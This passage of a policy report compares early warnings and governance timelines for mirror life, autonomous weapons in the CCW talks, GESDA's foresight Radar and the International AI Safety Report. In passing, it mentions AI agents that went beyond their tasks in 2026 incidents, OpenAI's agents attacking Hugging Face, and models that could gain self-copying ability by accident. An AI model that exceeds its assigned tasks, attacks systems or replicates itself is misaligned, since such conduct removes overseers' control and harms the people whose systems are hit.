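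A more practical dispute is how far short of a living mirror organism research should stop. A mirror ribosome could be a step towards a living mirror cell, but it might also make useful mirror proteins. The UK government warns that restricting components could harm legitimate research into medicines. It suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA instead, because many medical uses need only short pieces, while a genome needs long ones. It also points out that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in quantity, which gives researchers a motive to build an organism that could. WHO, however, expects better chemistry to meet the medical need. If chemistry falls short, the pressure to make these molecules in living mirror cells will grow.

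Supporters of strict limits can reply that the steps close to the organism are the worst place to stop, because by then the remaining work may be cheap and feasible for many laboratories. RAND proposed in July 2026 aiming to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to KZ24. Gérard Escher of GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, preferred a few clear, narrow red lines to a sweeping framework. The British proposal is closer to Escher's view and probably has the better chance of adoption, because a supplier can measure the length of a piece of DNA more easily than an inspector can judge a researcher's intentions.

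### Was there enough time?

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | December 2024 to December 2034 or later | At least 10 years |
| Start delay | December 2024 to January 2025 | 1 month |
| Preparation time by December 2026 | From January 2025 | 1 year 11 months, with no international rule yet |

The start delay is short only if the British roundtable counts, and a single government held it. If only an international body counts, the UN board's brief is a better starting point, and the delay is 15 months. The American funding ban came 19 months after the warning, so that one national instrument passes the test with more than eight years to spare.

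An international rule may still come too late. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 19 years to agree on how an existing ban applied to one class of chemicals, even with a permanent organisation to help them. RAND said in August 2026 that the field's most pressing deficit was the lack of a concerted effort to govern mirror biology, according to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026).

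The biologists of 1974 had no time to prepare in advance, because the technique already existed when they warned about it. They made time by pausing their work. Seven months passed between their letter and the conference, and another 16 months before the guidelines. A pause can therefore replace an early warning if everyone able to do the work respects it.

### Few laboratories and no product

Nobody sells mirror organisms or is known to be trying to build one, and an attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives mirror organisms' lack of practical benefit as a reason to set rules early. The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria gave up an ambition, but their decision didn't take revenue from any company or a treatment from any patient.

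Biologists largely agree about the mirror organism, which has no users, but disagree about the mirror-image molecules and machinery that medicine might need. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, a building block of proteins. The dispute suggests that agreement is easier before people depend on a technology. Adam Day of the United Nations University told the Geneva participants that the problem was "policy lag" rather than anticipation, saying that technologies often receive serious regulatory attention only after markets have come to depend on them.

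Having few capable laboratories may matter less. In 1974 many laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments, and the pause still held. But nearly all of them relied on a few public funders, who could later enforce the rules. Even where only a few countries have the capability, the others need some assurance. One participant in Geneva said that perhaps twelve states could pursue mirror life, and asked how the rest of the world could hold them to account if they drew the red lines themselves. Escher and Day pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and argued that states had kept complying because the benefits were broad.

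Frontier AI only briefly meets the condition that few laboratories can do the work. A handful of companies can train the most capable models, but comparable models that anyone can download have followed within about half a year. Frontier AI doesn't meet the condition that there is no product, because companies already sell these models to millions of customers. Private investors pay for the training, so no public funder could stop the work by refusing a grant. Biologists can also draw a line between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell, whereas an AI model that finds flaws in software for its owner can also find them for an attacker.

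Some narrower AI capabilities have no obvious customers. Few businesses would pay for a system that copies itself onto other people's computers, so developers might renounce it as easily as biologists renounced mirror bacteria. However, nobody can make a mirror cell without deliberately taking many difficult steps, whereas an AI developer could give a model the ability to copy itself by accident, while training it to be better at the programming and planning that customers do want.

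## Autonomous weapons: diplomatic talks since 2014

Autonomous weapons were harder to renounce than mirror bacteria, which nobody was using when biologists gave them up. When researchers asked governments to ban autonomous weapons in 2013, few armed forces had any, but several were paying to develop them. Diplomats began discussing the weapons within months, earlier than any other use of AI. By December 2026, after more than twelve years of talks, they had not agreed on a binding rule.

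An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers onto its target is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

### From the first warnings to an expert group

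In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That spring Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, recommended that states pause work on autonomous weapons. In October, 272 computer scientists, engineers and other researchers from 37 countries called for a ban. They saw no clear evidence that machines could identify targets accurately or judge whether an attack was proportionate, either then or in the foreseeable future.

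A month later the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

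In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding and mostly restate duties that states already had. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules at the next Review Conference, in December 2021.

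### How the talks used technical experts

At the first meeting, in May 2014, two roboticists debated in front of the delegates. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they don't feel fear or anger. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield replied that no machine could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant. The meeting had no way to resolve this scientific dispute.

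Outside the talks, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 that said autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". This was close to a capability forecast, but it gave no date or probability. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented a film in Geneva in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to hunt people. The film reached far more people than the official papers did.

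The formal group's "governmental experts" were mostly diplomats and military lawyers, with some engineers. They ran no tests of their own. Seismologists preparing for the nuclear test ban could compare recordings of the same earthquake, but armies would not let their rivals examine their drones. In September 2026 the United States suggested creating subgroups for particular legal and technical questions, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The seismologists had used such subgroups in the 1970s.

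### Why a definition took until 2026

Weapons can be autonomous to different degrees. Navies have relied for decades on air defence guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person would be too slow. A broad definition of autonomous weapons would cover these guns. In 2018, China proposed a narrow definition, limited to weapons that act without any human involvement, that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a state could safely agree to ban it, but the ban might not cover anything that anyone intends to build.

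The American delegation said in September 2026 that a definition of autonomous weapons had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was changing so fast and partly because nobody wanted to include too much or too little. Both reasons are credible, but the second is political as well as technical, because each delegation knew which of its own weapons a given wording would cover.

By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In the final days of negotiation, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained two choices in the wording, according to a UN transcript of 4 September. First, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended it for. Second, it excludes a weapon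 if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. So a missile fired at a column of tanks that an officer has identified would not count, but one sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley would.

The group adopted its report by consensus that night. It requires "control and human judgment" over these weapons, along with measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. But Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

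### How the consensus rule works

The CCW's 128 members adopt a decision only if none of them objects. A state can join a consensus despite reservations, as Turkey did in September while putting on record that the group's work should never become the basis of a binding instrument. Members need consensus on procedure as well as substance, so one state can hold up a conference before it discusses weapons. Russia did so on the first day of the November 2026 Review Conference, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

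The expert group works in the same way. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) quotes the group's last mandate, which gave it only ten days of meetings a year and required it to adopt its report by consensus. A government that disliked the subject could therefore block a paragraph of the report, the whole report, or the group's next mandate.

Frustrated states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by majority vote. These resolutions cannot bind governments, but the votes show how isolated the objectors are. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. The first two results in the table come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the third from Stop Killer Robots (2025), and the fourth from *UN sees progress on autonomous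 weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

| Vote | In favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | A UN report on states' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | Consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | Completion of the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

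Support stayed about the same while the requests became more ambitious, which suggests that most governments want negotiations. Only five countries opposed the 2025 resolution. However, the United States and Russia opposed a broader resolution on military AI that passed 166 to 5 the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A treaty without those two countries would leave out much of the world's military technology.

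### What each side wants, and why

About 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its main concern is that commanders cannot protect civilians from effects they cannot foresee. Austria says that without common rules, each country will interpret existing law in its own way. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will also obtain the weapons.

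Russia and Turkey hold that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, much as Arkin had argued in 2014. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States takes a similar but more flexible position. It wants to spell out how existing law applies and have states voluntarily share information about how they follow it.

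Supporters of a treaty accept that the law applies. They object that it requires people to make judgements about particular attacks, but nobody has agreed how much a person must know about an attack to make that judgement. This is the strongest argument for new rules, and the United States partly concedes it in its proposal, since there would be little to spell out if the answer were clear.

Some states would rather not set limits yet. India warned against "stigmatization" of new technology, wanted legitimate research left alone, and asked for time to keep deliberating. It also pointed out that countries face different threats. A country with a hostile neighbour may reasonably hesitate to renounce a weapon its neighbour is developing.

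The positions of other countries are less clear. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, lists France, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also says that European states, China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to consider one. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

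### November 2026: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres and the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November was the last realistic chance to even begin negotiating one before that deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate for the negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by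 consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither phrase was in the draft by half past three.

The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But because the instrument requires consensus, any member can still block it in 2028.

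Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames Washington as well as Moscow. Antena 3 quoted diplomats who said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a compromise. But RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States proposed taking five years, although Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

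### Autonomy in recent wars

In March 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops. A UN panel reported a year later that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had done so.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots, which has made autonomy more useful. A drone that can follow a target by itself for the last few hundred metres may still hit it after losing contact. In October 2023 a Ukrainian manufacturer said its drones had already carried out attacks without an operator. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one, though manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

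From October 2023, Israel used AI in Gaza to suggest targets that officers then approved. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-assisted targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, including American attacks on more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. A system that only suggests targets does not fit the September definition, but an officer who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may have little more control than one who activates an autonomous weapon.

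Armies seldom reveal how much a person was involved in a given attack, so it is hard to know how far autonomous killing has spread. Activists say drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but such weapons have not been widely deployed, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

### Was the early start enough?

For the timing test, the researchers' call of October 2013 can count as the first scientific warning. Sharkey had warned of armed robots in 2007, but using that date would not change the result. Rules were first needed in March 2020, if the Libyan drones could do what the UN panel described.

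| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | October 2013 to March 2020 | 6 years 5 months |
| Start delay | October 2013 to May 2014 | 7 months |
| Preparation time by December 2026 | From May 2014 | 12 years 7 months, with no binding rule |

The talks fail the test by more than six years, and they would still fail it if the need for a rule had arisen only in October 2023. They pass by four months if the guiding principles of 2019 count as an agreed rule, but that means little, since no army is known to have given up a weapon because of those principles.

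### Why the talks produced so little

Technical uncertainty explains part of the delay. Delegates could hardly regulate weapons they could not define, and some of the questions left open in September are difficult, such as when a state must review a weapon again after modifying its software. But uncertainty does not explain the result in November, because the members had agreed on a definition eleven weeks earlier and the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" was not a technical question.

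The consensus rule matters more. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted their 2021 decision on incapacitating chemicals although ten states voted against it, and a similar vote in the CCW would almost certainly have started negotiations on autonomous weapons. Yet the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same consensus rule, before any army had used them widely. Armies had other ways of disabling soldiers, and the ban still let them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. So states can agree by consensus to ban a weapon in advance, at least when they expect to lose little.

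Powerful states expect to lose a lot militarily from limits on autonomous weapons. Human approval takes time, needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, and limits how many drones one soldier can use. The weapons' military value is therefore the best explanation for the lack of a treaty, since the consensus rule allowed a few powerful states to block one. Ukraine was open to a protocol even though it depends on drones, which seems to count against this explanation. But the consensus rule also means that a government can support a treaty at little risk if it expects Russia to block it.

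The delay probably made agreement harder. A ban in 2014 would have denied armies weapons they hoped to have, but by 2026 they would have had to give up weapons they were using or expected to need soon. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the talks on biological weapons, admitted in November that "diplomats are very slow".

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They could still use the September definition, and no single country could stop them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because holding talks in several forums might deepen the divisions between states.

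## The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator: looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

When diplomats began talks on autonomous weapons, some armed forces were already paying to develop them. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) tries to start such discussions earlier, while a technology is still too immature for military use or a large market. The Swiss and Geneva governments created it in 2019 as a private foundation, and it works with companies as well as states.

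GESDA calls its approach anticipatory science diplomacy. Gual Soler, the lead author of its main statement on the subject, describes an "anticipatory window" between when people can first conceive of an advance and when they put it to use, and argues that intervention can achieve the most in this period. GESDA prefers to begin with benefits that several countries might want to share, whereas most official foresight concentrates on risks. It also prefers to let a coalition of willing governments, companies and universities try out a solution, and to offer it to the UN system afterwards.

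No single state can veto the start of such a coalition, so it avoids the problem that has held up the talks on autonomous weapons. But it has no authority over states that stay out, so although it can give poorer countries access to a computer, it can't stop a powerful country from building a weapon.

### From a list of advances to a trial

GESDA's approach has four stages. In the first, science anticipation, researchers identify advances that could change a great deal. In the second, GESDA acts as an "honest broker", bringing together scientists, diplomats, companies and citizens to discuss what an advance might mean. In the third, global action, some of these participants build a trial version of an institution or agreement. The fourth, capacity building, is training.

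One training exercise is the Quantum Diplomacy Game. Players first explore a future in which quantum computers have arrived but are poorly governed. They then return to the present, play scientists, diplomats, business people or journalists, and propose measures that might have prevented the problems they saw. Finally, they discuss whether their choices would have led to a better outcome.

### How researchers fill the Radar

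The first stage produces the Science Breakthrough Radar, a website that GESDA updates every year. Each full topic has four sub-fields, each with an entry for what might happen in 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA gathers the material mainly in online workshops of two to four hours, led by an academic. Participants receive three questions beforehand, about possible breakthroughs, the obstacles to them, and when researchers might overcome those obstacles. GESDA publishes the participants' names but not who said what. Its writers turn the discussion into text, which the participants can correct and the chair approves.

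The workshops do not aim for consensus, and the writers are supposed to keep differing views in the text. This protects unusual ideas that a committee might have removed. But the workshops allow only about 30 to 60 minutes to discuss each sub-field, including its next 25 years, and the text does not show how many researchers hold each view.

According to GESDA's *Special Briefing* (2022), 543 scientists from 52 countries contributed to the first edition, published in October 2021. For the 2026 edition, published in October 2025, *AI in 2026* (Heilprin, 2026) reports 2,390 researchers from 89 countries. This total probably includes everyone who has contributed since 2021, as GESDA said an earlier total of 2,100 did. If so, each edition after the first added about 460 new contributors on average, fewer than took part in 2021.

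The first edition listed 216 breakthroughs. It had 18 full topics and six shorter contributions, and 18 topics with four sub-fields each and three horizons per sub-field make exactly 216. The number therefore seems to come from the format rather than from what the scientists found. When a format requires an entry for every horizon, researchers have to provide one even if they have little idea what to expect.

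### What anticipation potential measures

GESDA also surveys researchers every year and combines their answers into a score for each sub-field, called its anticipation potential. The score gives equal weight to four parts:

- *R* is the likely effect on research, such as methods that other disciplines could use.
- *P* is the likely effect on people, societies and the planet.
- *T* is the time until major advances arrive, with a longer time scoring higher.
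- *O* is the openness of the field, which is greater if researchers could still take it in several directions.

Anticipation potential = (*R* + *P* + *T* + *O*) / 4

Suppose an AI advance expected within months scores 8 for research, 10 for people, 1 for time and 3 for openness, on an invented scale of 0 to 10. Its anticipation potential is the average, 5.5. A distant advance in another field that scores 6, 6, 9 and 9 gets 7.5, although it matters less and leaves far more time to prepare.

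GESDA says that the score "measures scope for action, not urgency", so a foreign minister should not use it to decide what to discuss this year. It is better suited to finding subjects that people could still influence but that few diplomats have considered.

GESDA does not always follow the scores either. An older version of the analysis, which also took into account how much attention a field was getting, gave the highest score to the care of the oceans. Much of the anticipatory work on quantum computing was already under way, according to that analysis, but GESDA still chose quantum computing for its best-known project. That may have been sensible, because a subject that already attracts attention also attracts companies and ambassadors willing to help.

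### The Open Quantum Institute

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time. Researchers are still working out which practical problems these computers will be good for. The 2021 Radar expected the first effects on society within five to ten years, beginning with cryptography.

GESDA's plan for the Open Quantum Institute dates from July 2021, three months before the first Radar came out, although Gual Soler presents the institute as the result of that finding. The plan and the Radar probably drew on the same preparatory briefs. In the plan, GESDA named two leaders, Matthias Troyer of Microsoft and Anousheh Ansari, the head of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. GESDA warned that states would fight over access to quantum technology and proposed an institute on neutral ground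 in Geneva to keep that access open.

A task force of researchers, companies, civil society groups, UN representatives and ambassadors in Geneva worked on the idea. Its members worried that most regions could not afford quantum computers, and that hardly anyone except defence and finance companies had so far explored how to use them. By the end of 2022, the members' organizations had agreed to contribute time and resources to a trial. By July 2025 the institute was at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with support from the Swiss bank UBS, so it depends partly on one of the two industries whose dominance had worried the task force.

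The institute has selected 18 problems faced by UN bodies and charities that a quantum computer might help to solve. One team is working with a non-profit research partnership on the search for new antibiotics, and another is working with UN-Habitat on finding leaks in water pipes. The institute also gives researchers in poorer countries access to quantum computers and simulators over the internet, and has designed a programming competition that organisers have used from Costa Rica to Ghana. None of this work yet shows that a quantum computer can find an antibiotic or a leak better than an ordinary computer.

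The institute shows that diplomats and companies can build something before a technology is in wide use. However, it asked for much less than an arms control treaty does. Countries that joined could gain knowledge and computing time without giving up a weapon or a product. Another goal of the 2021 plan was to ensure that people put quantum technology to acceptable uses, which is harder to agree on, but Gual Soler's 2025 account is much more about access.

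### What GESDA's researchers expect of AI

The 2026 Radar divides AI into four sub-fields, and GESDA summarizes researchers' expectations for each. "Alignment" in the table means making AI systems act according to human values.

| Sub-field | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) | Current designs improve, and new ones learn from less data | Models combine more kinds of information; alignment methods come into practical use | Adaptive creativity leads to breakthroughs in science and the arts |
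| World models and robots | Simple models of the physical world, tested in simulations | Better planning; robots that keep learning from experience | Human-like skill in handling objects, and advanced self-awareness |
| AI for science | Faster discovery in fields with plenty of data, such as astronomy | Routine use in simulations and in forming hypotheses | AI systems generate and test theories by themselves |
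| Foundations of AI | Better reasoning about causes; early safety constraints in the design | New methods replace those based on correlation | Alignment with human values and democratic ideals is standard |

Hacking does not appear in any of the 12 entries, though it was behind most of the AI incidents of 2026. The dates in the safety entries also seem late for a diplomat's purposes. Alignment methods would come into practical use around 2035, counting from the edition's publication, but AI agents had already gone beyond their tasks in the 2026 incidents. These gaps are not surprising, because the researchers were asked mainly about opportunities in their fields.

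GESDA also gives generative AI a low score for anticipation potential because the field is mature, people are well aware of its effects and its impact is relatively clear. World models and robots leave more scope for anticipation, since major advances are still close to ten years away and highly uncertain. The low score for generative AI is correct under GESDA's definition, but it does not mean that diplomats can neglect the subject.

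The claim that the impact is clear is harder to accept. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights*, which summarises the same edition, says it is "extraordinarily difficult" to know what will come next in AI. The researchers in the survey may have meant only that everyone now knows AI will matter. Governments also need to know which abilities will arrive and when, but the summary offers little on this except that progress is unlikely to continue smoothly.

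GESDA's director general, Marilyne Andersen, has admitted that AI does not fit the method well. In Swissinfo's *Can a science and diplomacy partnership save the world?* (2026), she said there is no longer any time between learning that a new technology is coming and its arrival. A race is already under way, so the safe period for discussing rules has passed. She still wants to use whatever notice remains.

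### How earlier expectations turned out

The five-year horizon of the first Radar ended in October 2026. In 2021, GESDA organized a panel on machine learning at a conference at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. The three panellists cannot represent all 543 contributors, but their views give some idea of what GESDA's experts expected at the time. According to GESDA's *We, humans, have to be able to interpret what algorithms say*, the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan hoped that within ten years algorithms would acquire common sense and be able to work with abstractions from the real world. He also said that formulating new fundamental principles would need human scientists.

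Halfway through those ten years, GESDA still writes that AI has no common-sense understanding of causes, so by its account Jordan's hope has not yet come true. Its researchers have moved away from his view on fundamental principles, since the 2026 edition suggests that AI systems may begin to contribute such principles within 25 years.

But governments should have watched which harmful tasks AI could complete, rather than whether it had common sense. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 regardless of whether they had common sense. What AI still lacks compared with a person is an important scientific question, but diplomats have more use for a forecast of the harmful tasks it will soon be able to complete.

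A later edition of the Radar, written after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, was more specific. GESDA's *Deeper machine learning* reported that larger models were improving at language and programming but were much less impressive at mathematics and logic. It said the models might be relying largely on memorisation, and that reasoning might require new methods. In 2026, models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which they could hardly have done by memorisation alone.

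Counting this as a wrong forecast would be unfair, because GESDA also reported that many researchers expected larger models to overcome the weaknesses well enough for many uses. Publishing both views without probabilities tells readers what the disagreement is about, but it makes the forecast hard to judge, because one of the views will turn out to be right whatever happens.

GESDA did adjust as AI progressed, acknowledging in a later edition that advances in AI had changed expectations of what computers can do within a single year. At the beginning of 2022, "Co-development, access & use of advanced AI" was one of its eight ideas for trial projects, but the plans for that year did not include it, and ChatGPT came out that November.

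### Switzerland takes the approach to the OSCE

In January 2026 Switzerland took over the chair of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states that includes the United States and Russia but not China. Heilprin, who writes for GESDA, reports that Switzerland made anticipating new technologies one of its priorities. This took the approach beyond GESDA's own meetings and into an official body where adversaries already talk to each other.

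On 7 May, Switzerland opened a two-day conference at CERN with 200 experts, the second of four events during its year chairing the OSCE. Vindobona's *Between Quantum Physics and Diplomacy* describes AI as a central theme. Sarah Spencer, the British technology envoy, said that AI could help detect crises early but could also spread disinformation rapidly. The OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, wanted the organization to help even adversaries find common standards for responsible use. Switzerland aimed to have a framework ready for the foreign ministers' meeting in Lugano in December.

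Participants brought existing disputes to the conference. British delegates condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and insisted that technological progress must go together with respect for sovereignty. The OSCE decides by consensus, so any framework needs Russia's agreement as well as Britain's. This requirement favours general principles over limits on particular systems.

### Early for quantum computing, late for AI

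For the timing test, the first Radar's publication can count as the warning in both cases, though a mild one. Others had warned about quantum computers and encryption years before, but an earlier date would not change the result. For AI, the date of need is again April 2026.

| Measure | Open Quantum Institute | AI at the OSCE |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | October 2021 to between 2026 and 2031: 5 to 10 years | October 2021 to April 2026: 4 years 6 months |
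| Start delay | October 2021 to the end of 2022 at the latest: up to 1 year 2 months | October 2021 to May 2026 at the latest: up to 4 years 7 months |
| Preparation time | To July 2025 at the latest: about 2 years 7 months | From the first conference to December 2026, if the framework was on schedule |

The institute passes the test by at least 15 months, if a task force with ambassadors counts as an official meeting. But it passes only as a way of sharing access and knowledge. It does not replace anyone's encryption, and under Mosca's rule, encryption has to be replaced well before a powerful quantum computer exists.

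An OSCE framework would have come eight months late even if it had been agreed on schedule. Switzerland could act only once it held the chair, so the timing depended on the chair's rotation rather than on what researchers had anticipated.

### Are possibilities enough?

GESDA has said from the start that it does not make forecasts. When it presented the first Radar, Michael Hengartner, who heads the board that oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, said, "we are not making predictions about the future." He called the entries potential scenarios that were worth discussing because so much was at stake. According to GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2021 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, his colleague Patrick Aebischer described that edition as a beta version that would never be perfect.

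This is a good answer to the complaint that the Radar has no probabilities, as long as people use the Radar to choose what to discuss. Biologists were right to discuss mirror life without knowing how likely it was. But the answer is weaker when a government wants to know how soon to act. An entry for a five-year horizon is a claim about timing, and GESDA has advertised the Radar's contents as ["breakthrough predictions"]. It can't expect readers to plan around the horizons without checking whether they turn out right.

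Many entries are too vague to check. "Generative models continue to improve" would be true of almost any five-year period. The edition before last year's listed 348 breakthroughs, more than a government with two science advisers can prepare for.

GESDA could fix part of this with little extra work. Its survey already asks researchers when they expect major advances, with answers from "now" to "beyond 25 years". If GESDA published the distribution of answers, diplomats could see whether nearly all the researchers or only a few expect an advance within five years. It could also ask outsiders to grade the five-year entries from 2021, now that those five years have passed.

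There is less evidence on whether the Radar changes decisions. Gual Soler says that Switzerland used GESDA's expertise as an elected member of the UN Security Council, and that a statement negotiated under Swiss leadership was the first to recognise the role of science in the Council's work. This shows that GESDA has access to diplomats, but not that the Council decided anything differently. Her claim that the Open Quantum Institute is the only forum of its kind is also GESDA's judgement of its own project. The outside journalist who wrote the Swissinfo article liked the idea, but she gives examples of harms that earlier discussion might have prevented, and none that GESDA did prevent.

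In October 2025 GESDA began a review of the Radar by a panel led by Stephen Toope, the head of a Canadian research institute. GESDA (2025) calls the panel independent, though it chose the ten members, and one is president of EPFL, which Aebischer used to lead. The panel was to meet in February 2026 to assess the Radar's content, methods and format, and how well GESDA works with researchers. Its remit doesn't include asking governments whether the Radar has changed what they do.

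## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment written for governments

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that starts from what researchers have already found, whereas GESDA asks researchers what might happen over the next 25 years. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on the dangers. Governments commissioned it at a summit in 2023, and experts they nominate comment on the drafts.

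### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It commissioned a "state of the science" report there with a one-year mandate and the support of 28 countries and the EU, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report.

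The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It warned that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". Ninety-six experts produced the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

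Annual editions soon proved too infrequent, so the team published a short update on capabilities in October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. An update on safeguards followed in November, and the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

The team had each full edition ready for a summit, but the summits were changing. Paris held an "AI Action Summit", where the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation". New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. According to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed the removal of "safety" from the name. The assessment had been one of the main results of Bletchley, but in New Delhi it competed for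 attention with about 700 sessions on topics ranging from ethics to jobs. Bengio had not expected a treaty there. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that such summits help governments coordinate informally.

### Who has the last word

More than 30 people write the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of the chapters. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel, which consists of nominees of governments and international organisations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government set these procedures unilaterally and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control.

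At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries line by line, and a full report typically takes five to seven years. Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved, but critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions for the sake of compromise. Bengio's team can write faster and more bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore its report.

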